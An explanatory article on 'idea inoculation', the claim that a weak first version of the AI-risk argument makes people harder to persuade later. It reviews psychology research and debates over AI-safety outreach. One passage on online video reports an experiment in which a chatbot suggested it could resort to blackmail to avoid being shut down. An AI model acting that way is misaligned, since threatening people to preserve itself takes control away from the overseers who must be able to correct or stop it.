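# Idea inoculation: does a weak first version of the AI risk argument make people harder to persuade?

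## What idea inoculation is and where the term comes from

Idea inoculation is the claimed effect in which hearing a weak version of an idea makes a person harder to persuade with a strong version later. The name comes from vaccination, in which a weakened germ prepares the body to fight off the real one. The term spread among rationalists, a loose community interested in reasoning well that gathers around the website LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on thinking and decision-making. Many rationalists also worry that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and some have used idea inoculation as a reason to be careful about how, and how widely, they warn the public.

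An invented example shows how idea inoculation could happen. An accountant first hears about AI risk at lunch, from a colleague who half remembers a podcast. She comes away thinking the claim is that robots will turn evil. She decides that machines can't hate anybody because they have no feelings, and stops taking the subject seriously. A year later, a friend who knows the field tries to explain the argument properly, without any claim that machines will hate us. Duncan Sabien, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, says roughly that it is far easier to build a very capable system that doesn't care whether humans flourish than to build one that does. The accountant's point about feelings doesn't answer that argument, but she mistakes her friend's explanation for the claim she rejected a year earlier and gives the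 same reply.

Lunches like the first one do happen. In *How/When Should One Introduce AI Risk Arguments to People*, one advocate admits to struggling to raise the subject without seeming obsessive, and to having some half-baked conversations about it with co-workers and friends. Anecdotes can't show whether such conversations leave the listeners harder to persuade.

### Cowpox, Mithras and the CFAR workbook

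Rationalists described the idea before they had a name for it. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote about it in *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014), whose title refers to the mild disease that early vaccinators used against smallpox. In his example, someone tells a Christian that Christianity is false because Jesus is a copy of the warrior-god Mithras. The Christian reads in a history book that this is untrue, comes to see atheists as people who say silly things about Mithras, and is more suspicious of the next argument against Christianity. Alexander thought this process was mostly unconscious.

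The Christian has learned something about the people who argue that way and applies it to whatever they say next, even if their next argument shares no premise with the Mithras claim.

Alexander's main concern was broader, though. He worried about people who repeatedly debunk homeopathy and moon-landing hoaxes for fun. Because they never feel tempted by these beliefs, they come to think that false beliefs are always easy to spot, and end up vaccinated against doubt in general. Idea inoculation, as people later used the term, is the narrower Mithras claim that weak arguments for a position make the listener more resistant to stronger arguments for it.

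Alexander presented the narrow claim as known psychology. The social psychologist William McGuire did propose an inoculation theory in the early 1960s (ProSocial World, 2022), but he intended it to protect beliefs. The weakened arguments in his theory also came with explicit refutations (*When Truth Misleads*, 2026), whereas the Christian has to find one without help.

Sabien was using the phrase "idea inoculation" by about the end of 2015, as CFAR's newest instructor. A LessWrong user who had never attended a workshop had compiled their own guide to CFAR's techniques, and Sabien explained why CFAR had not published one. The techniques are hard to learn from text, and copies would get worse as people quoted fragments out of context. Sabien also worried that people who had seen a garbled version, or had tried and failed to learn from text, would be much less receptive to a better explanation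 afterwards. At its own workshops, CFAR often asked participants not to read a section of the workbook until after the corresponding session. Sabien said that if a not-quite-right version of the curriculum trended online for a single day, it might undo all the good CFAR had done so far. This was a teacher's judgement, not a measured result, and Sabien did not ask the user to take the guide down.

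### Why a long distance makes for a weak first version

Sabien's "Idea Inoculation + Inferential Distance", posted on LessWrong under the name Conor Moreton, popularized the term. The post later disappeared from the site, at least for a time, along with most of Moreton's other posts. The replies preserve its argument, and one of them quotes a passage from it.

Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion a speaker wants to explain. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* describes these steps as missing foundations, the concepts that two people must share before the point can get across. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays LessWrong formed around. He argued in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* that people systematically underestimate the number of steps.

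Yudkowsky's explanation is evolutionary. Early humans lived in bands of at most 200 people who all knew roughly the same things. Someone who found a new oasis had to say where it was, but never had to explain what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. Nobody needed more than about one step of explanation to understand anybody else. A person who said something with no obvious support was probably lying or foolish, and Yudkowsky thinks modern listeners still react as if this were true. Explainers go back one step when they need to go back several.

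In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist defends evolution by saying that it is the simplest explanation. Physicists find this a powerful argument because they learn a history in which simple theories repeatedly succeeded. Most other people find it only mildly interesting, so a biologist who treats it as decisive looks arrogant to them, and the biologist concludes that they are idiots. The hunter-gatherer story is speculative, but the biologist's mistake is easy to recognise without it.

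Sabien joined the two ideas. One reader summed up the result by saying that a quick or bad explanation of a complex idea leaves the listener with a misrepresentation, and that the listener then treats later explanations as repeats of it. The accountant's lunch is a good example. To follow her friend's version of AI risk, she would need to know that engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. She would also need to see that training can leave a system with aims nobody chose, and that a capable enough system could do terrible damage pursuing them without hating anyone. Her friend can explain perhaps one of these steps in ten minutes over lunch. Without the others, she hears about a powerful machine that harms people for no stated reason, and most listeners will assume the reason is malice.

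The ideas that most need a long explanation are also the most likely to reach people in a poor version first. If inoculation is real, it harms those ideas most.

Readers on LessWrong liked the post, and the site's editors promoted it. One reader was glad to have a catchy name for something the community had known since Alexander's essay. Another pointed out that social scientists had used both the term and the concept for a while. Two readers objected to Sabien's account of distance, in which people who share a town, schools and income bracket and also read LessWrong start out close together. One thought that a class in economics could matter more than most of the factors Sabien listed. The other felt much further from childhood friends than from the typical classmate at a coding bootcamp.

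In the most awkward reply, a reader brought up the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more the more often one meets them. A clumsy first mention of AI risk might make the second one feel familiar and therefore more acceptable. The reader admitted that it is hard to know in advance whether this effect or inoculation will be stronger. If a poor first hearing can plausibly help or hurt, the story about the accountant is weak evidence that it hurts, however natural it sounds.

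CFAR itself became less sure that its concerns about idea inoculation were justified. It released its workbook to the public in 2020, and somebody asked why in the discussion under *CFAR Participant Handbook now available to all*. Part of the answer was that people wanted it and that CFAR was "not sure our previous 'idea inoculation' concerns are actually valid". The main reason given was a general push to make CFAR's work more visible.

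Sabien's later career suggests that someone can worry about garbled first versions of the argument and still want a very large audience for a version they think is good. In 2025 MIRI published a book about AI risk for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Sabien wrote that it "feels like a slam dunk".

### The exact claim

The accountant may have been unpersuadable all along. Whether the lunch made her harder to persuade depends on what would have happened without it, so we have to state the claim as a comparison between two groups. One hears the weak version and later the strong version, while the other hears only the strong version. Idea inoculation occurs if fewer people in the first group end up persuaded.

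*Effective outreach* (rsturrock, 2021) proposed an experiment based on this idea. It was posted on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do good as effectively as they can. Student volunteers would be randomly assigned to hear a highly rated speaker on effective altruism, a poorly rated one, or a speaker on an unrelated topic. Two weeks later, each group would be split evenly among the same three kinds of talk, with surveys along the way. The most important comparison is between students who hear the poor speaker and then the good one, and students who hear the unrelated talk and then the good one. The post did not include any results.

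Some invented figures show what such a trial could find. Take four groups of 100 similar people each.

| What the group hears | Persuaded at the end (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| The weak version only | 12 |
| The strong version only | 40 |
| The weak version, then the strong one | 25 |

Hearing only the weak version slightly raises the number of people who accept the conclusion, from 10 to 12. Among people who go on to hear the strong version, 25 accept the conclusion if they heard the weak version first, compared with 40 if they didn't. The inoculation effect is this drop of 15.

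Backfire, unlike inoculation, is an immediate move away from the position a message argues for. It would appear in the first two rows if the weak version left fewer than 10 people persuaded. These figures show inoculation but no backfire. An advocate who surveyed listeners straight after the weak message would see a gain of 2 points and call it a modest success. The loss appears only when somebody delivers the strong version and compares the results with those of a second group.

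The comparison should also be between how many people in each group end up persuaded, not how many the strong message moves. Suppose the first message had been fairly good and persuaded 35 people, and the strong message then brought the total to 40. The strong message would have moved only 5 people, compared with 30 in the group that heard only that message. That could look like resistance, but both groups end with 40 people persuaded, and nobody has become harder to reach.

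Whether the weak message does harm overall depends on the share of people, *q*, who ever hear the strong one. Per hundred people, the weak message gains 2 × (1 − *q*) and loses 15 × *q*, so it does net harm when *q* is above 2/17, or about 12 percent. With these figures, a clumsy campaign gains slightly more people than it loses if few people in its audience will ever hear a better argument, but it loses many more than it gains if the audience is students about to take a good course on the subject.

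"Weak" can mean that a speaker leaves out steps, gets them wrong, or explains them correctly but unpleasantly. A poorly rated speaker might do any of these, so even a clear result from the proposed trial would not show whether listeners had learned to resist an argument or had only come to dislike the people who make it. rsturrock also noticed that much of the existing research seemed to concern deliberate inoculation, in which people are given refutations, whereas advocates worry about inoculating people by accident.

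### Filters and false alarms

Some people hear a poor argument for AI risk and avoid the subject from then on. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes this filter, in which only people persuaded by the first arguments go on to hear the deeper ones. Believers then find that nearly everyone who knows the arguments agrees with them, which makes them more confident than they should be. The filter is easy to confuse with inoculation because both produce sceptics who know only the bad version. But a person who never hears the strong version has not resisted it. If the accountant had only avoided her friend, the remedy would have been to get her attention, and the strong argument might then have worked on her as well as on anyone else.

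Crying wolf, which means losing credibility after alarms that don't come true, is also different from idea inoculation. In 2023, when prominent AI scientists and company heads were signing warnings about extinction, an EA Forum contributor worried that this success had come too early. The contributor thought that AI capable of such harm was probably more than ten years off, so by 2028 the furore might look a bit silly, and it would be harder to win political support just as the danger became real. The contributor advised saying plainly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive.

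One reply was that AI would still be doing more and more impressive things in the 2030s, so few people would feel fooled. The contributor conceded that this was a strong counter-argument. Someone else disagreed, expecting that useful and apparently harmless systems would themselves lead people to say the alarmists had been wrong.

The 2023 warnings could have been very clear and still have damaged their authors' credibility if the years passed quietly, and the more people they convinced, the more people could feel misled. Inoculation can happen without a failed forecast. The accountant was supposedly harder to persuade by the end of lunch. An extra hour of careful explanation might have prevented that, but it wouldn't restore the credibility of a warning whose date had passed. The trial that rsturrock proposed would separate the two effects fairly well, because two weeks is too short for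 a forecast about the coming decades to fail.

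## Why a weak first version might create resistance

Idea inoculation takes its name and much of its authority from William McGuire, whose experiments show that a small dose of criticism can protect a belief. During the Korean War, many American prisoners seemed to give up basic beliefs quickly, and one possible use of McGuire's research was to prepare soldiers for that kind of pressure. McGuire thought the beliefs people never question were the most vulnerable. A person who has never heard an argument against brushing their teeth has no practice in defending the habit, much as someone raised in a germ-free room has no resistance to germs.

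### What McGuire's experiments found

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this in 1961. They used four beliefs that hardly any student doubted: that people should brush their teeth after every meal, that they should have a chest X-ray every year, that penicillin has been a great benefit, and that most mental illness isn't contagious. Students came to two one-hour sessions, two days apart. In the first, they worked on material about some of these beliefs, which either gave extra reasons for a belief or gave arguments against it and refuted each one. In the second, they read strong attacks, including one on a belief the first session hadn't covered. They rated each belief from 1 (definitely false) to 15 (definitely true).

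Students who saw no attack rated the beliefs 13.26 on average, according to *Communication Theories* (Severin and Tankard, 1979). *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on 679 Dutch students, using one belief about antibiotics and one about investing in education. The table shows how strongly students held the beliefs after the strong attack.

| What students read beforehand | Belief after the attack, 1961 | Belief after the attack, 2023 |
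|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.64 | 10.91 |
| Reasons for the belief | 7.39 | 10.97 |
| Arguments against it, with refutations | 10.33 | 11.51 |

Extra reasons for the belief barely helped in either experiment. Refutations helped a great deal in 1961 but only modestly in 2023, when they left belief 0.6 points higher than no preparation did. For the antibiotics belief alone, Fransen and colleagues found no reliable difference in how far belief fell between refutations and no preparation. They also dropped 188 students who rated either belief below 10. They took these ratings after the first message, so the cutoff would have removed any student whose belief the weakened attack had sharply lowered. This could make inoculation look more effective than it was.

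In 2010, Banas and Rains pooled many later inoculation studies. Based on the effect sizes that Fransen and colleagues quote from them, inoculation had an advantage of a little over 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) over no preparation, and about half that over supportive arguments. Banas and Rains left out McGuire's own experiments because his papers reported too few statistics.

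Much recent work on inoculation measures how well people tell reliable content from manipulative content, rather than how strongly they resist a later argument. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos consistently improved this ability. If a weak argument for AI risk had the same effect, it would help advocates, because people who had become better at judging arguments would be more willing to accept a good one.

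### How the accountant differs from McGuire's students

McGuire's results fit the accountant's case poorly. To apply them, we have to treat "AI won't wipe us out" as the protected belief, her colleague's muddled account as the weakened attack, and her friend's explanation as the strong attack.

McGuire's students were already almost certain of their beliefs, whereas the accountant may have had no view about AI before lunch. McGuire doubted that all his findings would hold for controversial beliefs, because people who hold them already know that others disagree. But Compton, van der Linden and colleagues (2021) report in *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* that "therapeutic" inoculation can have positive effects even on people who hold the position the researchers want to change. So inoculation may not require a firm prior belief.

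The speaker's purpose is a bigger difference. McGuire began his refutations by telling students that their belief was obviously true, but that they might occasionally hear misguided attacks on it. The accountant's colleague wants her to accept the attack. In inoculation theory, the first message works partly through threat, which *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* describes as the recognition that a position is vulnerable. According to the communication researchers Compton and Ivanov, most of this threat may come from an explicit warning that someone will challenge your view. The accountant gets no such warning, and her colleague's argument seems so feeble that she feels safer than before, which is nearly the opposite of what McGuire intended. It isn't clear how much this matters, because Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened.

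The friend's argument also differs from the colleague's. A follow-up experiment in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) compared attacks that repeated the arguments students had just seen refuted with attacks that used new ones. Without preparation, an attack cut belief from 12.44 to 9.94. Students who had read refutations ended at 12.16 if the attack repeated the old arguments, but at 9.96 if it used new ones, so the refutations gave no protection against new arguments.

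In that experiment the attack came straight after the refutations. McGuire suspected that people need time to think of further defences, because two other experiments, with gaps of two days and a week, had found protection against new arguments. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) describes an experiment with a one-week gap. An attack with no preparation cut belief to 5.73, but students who had first read refutations of arguments not used in the attack ended at 8.70. They also found the attack less believable. Students with no preparation rated the credibility of its arguments at 53.69 out of 70, compared with 45.20 among those who had seen the same arguments refuted. Refutations of different arguments lowered the rating by a statistically similar amount.

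In the McGuire result closest to idea inoculation, people were less impressed by arguments against a belief after seeing different ones answered. Alexander's Christian reacted the same way after finding the Mithras claim answered in a history book, but in both cases someone had supplied the answer.

Some people hear a refutation at the same time as the argument for AI risk. In *The Inoculated News Consumer*, Compton (2011) argued that news programmes probably inoculate viewers, whether or not anyone intends it. In *Unintended inoculation in broadcast news* (2012), Compton set out to study programmes in which one guest makes a case and another answers it. A television debate in which one guest argues clumsily for AI risk and a competent sceptic replies is much closer to McGuire's set-up than hearing the argument from a colleague at lunch.

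### When nobody supplies the answer

McGuire and Papageorgis did ask some students to write their own defences. According to Vinson, each student got a sheet that stated a belief, gave a one-sentence argument against it and left space for a reply. The accountant at lunch also had to come up with her own answer. Severin and Tankard report that writing protected beliefs less well than reading did. The researchers had expected this, because people have little practice in defending beliefs that nobody attacks. Fransen and colleagues treated the results of the two methods as the same, and Luttrell, who hosts the psychology podcast *Opinion Science*, calls it an open question which works better. Even the students who wrote were told to argue back, while most people at lunch would probably change the subject.

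Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty ran a more direct test in 2002. They had students argue against a message in favour of compulsory final-year exams, without giving them any refutations. All the students got the same message, but the researchers told some that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Students who resisted the message became more certain of their original view only if they thought it was strong. The extra certainty also affected how well they resisted later attacks.

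This is a difficulty for idea inoculation. If the accountant can tell that her colleague's argument is weak, defeating it shouldn't make her more confident in her view. It might if she thinks it is the best argument anyone has, which is an easy mistake for someone who has heard only one.

### Taking the second version for the first

Sabien's explanation, that people mistake a later version of the argument for the caricature they remember, doesn't depend on McGuire's theory. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that first impressions of this kind persist. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that misinformation still had a large effect on people's beliefs after a correction, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. The effect was stronger when people had thought of their own reasons to believe the misinformation.

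However, the corrections in those studies also had large effects, between 1.14 and 1.33 standard deviations. If the accountant's friend starts by saying that nobody serious expects machines to hate us, that should remove much of the misunderstanding, though probably not all of it. The accountant's mistake is also unusual because it is about what other people are arguing, and the misinformation studies are only indirect evidence about mistakes of that kind.

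The friend's explanation comes a year after the lunch, but in the studies that Banas and Rains pooled, resistance declined after about two weeks. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises newer experiments in which memory of the intervention was the better predictor of lasting protection. An evil robot is easier to remember than a paragraph about toothbrushing, so resistance created by the caricature could last longer than the kind McGuire studied.

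The accountant may also feel that she already knows the argument and stop paying attention before her friend reaches the unfamiliar part. McGuire gave a similar explanation for why extra reasons did so little to protect the health beliefs. He thought students were so sure of these beliefs that more reasons seemed like "belaboring the obvious", so they made little use of the reasons. The same reasons helped more when students also read refutations. Against new arguments, belief ended at 10.54 with supporting reasons alone, 9.96 with refutations alone and 11.25 with both. McGuire thought the refutations had shaken students' confidence enough to make them take the supporting reasons seriously. He inferred this from the belief scores and did not measure attention. If he was right, people who feel they already know an argument are harder to reach, but a speaker can regain their attention by first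 showing them that they have missed something.

Some first versions do harm because of who delivers them. According to Charles Osgood and Percy Tannenbaum's congruity theory, people try to keep their opinion of a speaker in line with their opinion of whatever the speaker praises, so praise from a disliked source makes a thing less attractive. Tannenbaum asked 405 college students to rate three sources (labour leaders, the *Chicago Tribune* and Senator Robert Taft) and three subjects (gambling, abstract art and accelerated college programmes), and later had them read newspaper clippings in which the sources praised or criticised the subjects. Severin and Tankard report that the students' attitudes to both the sources and the subjects changed in the directions the theory implied.

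If the accountant thinks her colleague is a crank, AI risk may come to seem like a crank's subject. But the same theory implies that support for the idea from someone she admires should improve her opinion of it again. The clippings experiment shows that an unpopular supporter can damage an idea's reputation, but not that a popular supporter would have less success afterwards.

### A weak argument as evidence against the claim

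Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found in 2011 that a weak argument for a claim can make people believe it less, which is called the weak evidence effect. In one experiment, people who read a weak reason to expect a public policy to achieve its aim thought success less likely than people who read no reason. Yet when people judged the reason separately, they thought it counted in favour of success. A natural explanation is that people expect a better argument, and when they don't get one, they conclude that the claim is probably unfounded.

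That can be a sensible way to think. Suppose the accountant is initially 20 percent confident that the AI risk argument is right. She thinks that if it were right, she would hear an argument as weak as her colleague's with probability 0.2, because supporters would usually have something better, and that if it were wrong, the probability would be 0.7. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by the ratio of these probabilities (the likelihood ratio), which is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Her odds then fall from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 0.07, which means she is about 7 percent confident.

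Her friend then gives her a strong argument, with a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplying again brings her odds to about 0.36 and her belief to about 26 percent. Without the lunch, the same argument would have raised her odds from 0.25 to 1.25 and her belief to about 56 percent. The lunch seems to have lowered her final belief by 30 percentage points, even though nobody in the story was irrational.

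The mistake is in the second multiplication. The accountant lowered her belief only because she took the weak argument as a sign that nothing better existed. Once her friend shows her a better one, she should withdraw that inference and end up at 56 percent, as if she had never heard the weak argument. The strong argument should surprise her more after the weak one, so its likelihood ratio should be 17.5 instead of 5, which exactly offsets the earlier drop in her belief.

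So the weak evidence effect can't produce lasting resistance by itself in a listener who reasons well. But she might decide at lunch that the subject is silly, then nod politely through her friend's explanation a year later without following it. If half the people in her position do this and stay at 7 percent, while the others reach 56 percent, the group's average belief will be about 31 percent. Unlike people who avoid the subject altogether, everyone in this group has sat through the strong version, so the lower average would count as idea inoculation in an experiment.

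The first drop also depends on how good an argument she expects from the speaker. She wouldn't expect the best argument from a colleague who half remembers a podcast. If such a colleague would give a weak argument 65 percent of the time when the claim is true and 70 percent when it is false, hearing one lowers her belief only from 20 percent to 19. The same argument from a well-known scientist could lower it much more, because she would expect a scientist to know the best one. Tormala and Petty's result is consistent with this, since the students in their study became more certain only after resisting a message they thought was strong.

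Fernbach and colleagues didn't think disappointed expectations explained their own results, though. In one experiment, they ruled out the possibility that people were taking the weak reason as a sign that no stronger one existed. They concluded that people focus on the weak cause they are given and forget the other ways the outcome could come about. A strong argument would presumably remind them of those other ways, so this explanation gives no clear reason for the drop to last either. The researchers measured only backfire and didn't test whether people went on to resist a better argument.

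### Why a first hearing might help

The mere-exposure effect, which a LessWrong reader raised against Sabien, could make even a poor first version useful. Robert Zajonc demonstrated the effect in 1968 with nonsense words, made-up Chinese characters and photographs of faces, but people learned nothing about these beyond how they looked.

But a nonsense word contains no claim to reject. The accountant heard a claim and dismissed it with an objection, so the next mention may remind her of that objection as well as sound familiar. Mere exposure seems more likely to help with her neighbour at the table, who was looking at a phone, caught something about AI and extinction, and never formed an opinion.

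## The argument for careful AI risk outreach, and the objections

Even if a weak first version does make people harder to persuade, advocates don't necessarily have to hold back. A poor explanation of AI risk may still be worth giving to people who would never have heard a good one. The argument for holding back needs four premises:

1. Mass or amateur outreach usually presents AI risk badly.
2. People who first hear a bad presentation are harder to persuade later.
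3. The damage is hard to undo.
4. Without that outreach, the same people would hear a better case in time.

If all of these hold, advocates should make fewer attempts, leave them to skilled people, and prefer high-fidelity outreach. High-fidelity formats, such as long conversations and courses, keep an idea's details intact but reach fewer people.

### Who has argued for caution

A doctoral student once asked on LessWrong how to get friends to take AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) seriously. One commenter warned about idea inoculation, saying that bad outreach could make alignment look like a stupid, low-status concern of cranks, and that this impression might be extremely hard to reverse. The commenter was mostly relieved that so few people were attempting outreach, and was happy to leave it to people like Andrew Critch, who gave talks in person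 with institutional backing. The commenter considered talking to close friends fairly safe, but saw danger in appeals to large communities and the general public.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had a more general theory. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, compared outreach to the telephone game, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. In this model, a format has high fidelity if it can cover many ideas in depth, reaches people in a setting where they are willing to change their minds, and gives the speaker feedback. A long personal conversation does well on these criteria, while a heated argument on Twitter fails all of them. Vaughan's example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. A philosophy paper had taken 15 pages to explain the idea, and newspapers reduced it to headlines like "Join Wall Street.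 Save the world." CEA moved away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts and meetings in person.

Garbled headlines are only a problem if they do lasting harm. To explain how they could, Vaughan borrowed a model from Owen Cotton-Barratt that separates how much people know about an idea (awareness) from how favourably they feel about it (inclination). Raising awareness alone can win some supporters soon while reducing the number who might ever join. The invented figures for groups of 100 people follow this pattern. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* concludes that outreach should raise both, but acknowledges in a footnote that inclination is harder to change, so CEA concentrated on informing people who were already well disposed. Neither Vaughan nor CEA supported these models of how a movement might grow with measurements, and both were writing about effective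 altruism as a whole.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave similar advice about AI. He thought nearly everyone could help spread the important ideas, but he wanted listeners to end up able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth. He warned that shouting that AI development should be illegal could do more harm than good, if only because people would associate the idea with being annoying. He feared partial understanding more than resistance. In his example, you tell a friend that AI could be very powerful and very dangerous, but the friend grasps only the part about power and rushes to make sure the right country builds it first. Karnofsky said he had seen something like this happen several times.

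In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) recommended reaching ordinary people through comedians, newspapers and popular podcasts. But Ruthenis thought that PauseAI, a group that protests for a halt to AI development, was acting too early. Ruthenis argued that most people had no view about AI risk yet, so small protests would make "those crazy fringe protestors" their first exposure to it, and that would be "lethal" to later attempts at persuasion.

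### Whether mass outreach has to be weak

The size of an audience is a poor guide to how good a version of the argument it hears. The accountant heard about AI risk from one colleague over lunch, the kind of outreach the LessWrong commenter thought fairly safe. Although a conversation leaves room for detail, the colleague had none to give. A book can reach far more people and still explain every step, which may be why Vaughan counted books among the better formats. The doctoral student also reasonably replied to the commenter that many people doing fairly good outreach might achieve more than a few doing it superbly.

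Online video gives advocates a strong incentive to simplify. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video by Drew Spartz about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. After the video flopped, Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in the research paper, and it reached 10 million views. The British campaign group ControlAI instead sponsored an episode of SciShow, an established science channel, which got 1.8 million views. Professional science presenters may well explain AI risk better than the average advocate does, but they may also be unconvinced by it. Hank Green, who made the paid episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it's silly to believe AI would kill us.

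Nate Soares, who runs MIRI with Yudkowsky and wrote its book with him, thinks cautious advocates are wrong about which version of the argument is weak. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more plainly that AI could cause extinction. They didn't, and the bill was vetoed. Politicians treated such proposals as attempts to burden an ordinary young industry or protect its biggest companies. Soares finds this understandable, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners can tell when something is "fishy". A watered-down message may therefore give the argument the poor first hearing that cautious advocates want to avoid.

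One of the bill's authors drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both views. His better evidence is the response to the book, which doesn't soften its message. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and praise from people who agreed to read a book is weak evidence about those who wouldn't. The bill's author also pointed out that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

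An organiser at PauseAI came to agree with Soares after spending about a year trying to recruit people over issues such as copyright, with the hope of raising the risk of extinction later. When a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody joined PauseAI.

Blunt advocates can still make the same mistake as Yudkowsky's biologist. Soares recommends talking about the danger as an obvious, serious threat. One person who replied agreed that advocates shouldn't seem ashamed, but said it's usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious.

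### Whether a bad first hearing creates resistance

Ruthenis's fear that protests make people harder to persuade is based on a paper about changing public opinion. According to Ruthenis's summary, people who know a lot about a subject are hard to persuade. A failed attempt leaves the listener knowing more, so the next attempt should be harder. But Ruthenis also says that passers-by learn very little about a cause from a protest. If so, protests can't create much resistance by adding to what people know. Any resistance they do create is more likely to come from the impression they leave of the protesters.

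Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause in AI development, replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones and that the supposed backfire is "baseless". Ruthenis asked for evidence that small protests help. Elmore answered that nobody has a good dataset, because past movements differ in too many uncontrolled ways, but was confident anyway. Another commenter, relying on judgement as Elmore and Ruthenis were, doubted that years of small protests usually come before large ones, and thought that starting early was somewhat likely to cause a little inoculation.

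*Protest movements* reports a survey around disruptive climate protests in Britain, which found no fall in support for climate policies. This is some evidence against backfire, but not against resistance to a later argument.

In 2023, a LessWrong advocate of public outreach went further and disputed rationalists' assumption that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had inoculated the public against serious concern about AI. When the advocate finally raised the subject with friends outside technology, they agreed at once and finished some of the arguments themselves. The films seemed to have left them thinking that something similar would probably happen one day, and ChatGPT had made it feel real.

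If evil robots on film were enough to make people dismiss AI risk, we would expect many more to react like the accountant. But friends are an easy audience, and some will agree out of politeness. We also don't know how they would have reacted if they had never seen the films. Karnofsky had the opposite impression, that people tend to balk at anything that sounds like science fiction.

Defenders of caution can reply that they worry more about technical audiences than about ordinary people. The same advocate found arguing with computer enthusiasts online "soul-crushing", and had avoided talking to non-technical friends because of it. Machine learning researchers have more reason to reject a muddled account because they can spot its technical errors, and they may have already heard several. Ruthenis thought nearly all of them had made up their minds by 2025.

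### Whether the damage lasts

AI researchers are also the best test of whether a bad reputation is permanent. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until fairly recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. This is close to what the LessWrong commenter feared, yet the field has since become more accepted. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

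Politicians' attitudes seem to have changed too. At a White House briefing in 2023, a reporter asked about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and other journalists struggled not to laugh. By mid-2026, 39 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities.

A defender could say that both groups would have been persuaded sooner without the early ridicule, or that the converts are mostly newcomers who never heard the bad version. Either could be true, but if the damage can fade within a few years as AI improves, it is much easier to undo than the commenter thought. AI systems that people can see and use may have done more to repair the argument's reputation than any advocate.

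Ruthenis's account also includes a partial remedy. People who resist new beliefs may still respond to framing, which changes how much weight they give to things they already believe, and framing supposedly works better on people who know a subject well. An advocate talking to a sceptical engineer might start from the engineer's own experience of software doing something nobody intended. Ruthenis expected most attempts at this to go badly.

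### What people would hear otherwise

By 2026, most people have probably heard about AI risk before a skilled advocate reaches them. Apart from the films, news outlets report extinction warnings from well-known researchers, and AI companies issue their own. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is. Alexander thinks the evidence clearly refutes the idea that the warnings are a corporate plot. Still, someone who first hears of extinction as a marketing trick can dismiss every later advocate's argument as more marketing.

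Both sides also pay for attention. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 虎嗅网 on who is producing anxiety about AI, reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, put $8 million into advertising in key American states. Build American AI, which opposes regulation, offered creators $5,000 for each optimistic message. Careful advocates don't stop this spending by staying silent.

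*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong* makes the same objection to CEA's avoidance of social media. Its author, who had trained more than 500 activists, accepts that social media is a poor place for nuance. But the author argues that if a movement stays away, people will encounter an "almost you", a version of the movement presented by critics and half-informed supporters, and some will never look into the real one.

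Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's lobbying campaign, takes almost the opposite view of the audience. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he says that most lawmakers and laypeople have not heard about extinction risk. He considers persuading them the easiest step, and thinks it is harder to get their attention, inform them and find something they can do. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to hearing about superintelligence, but in little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation.

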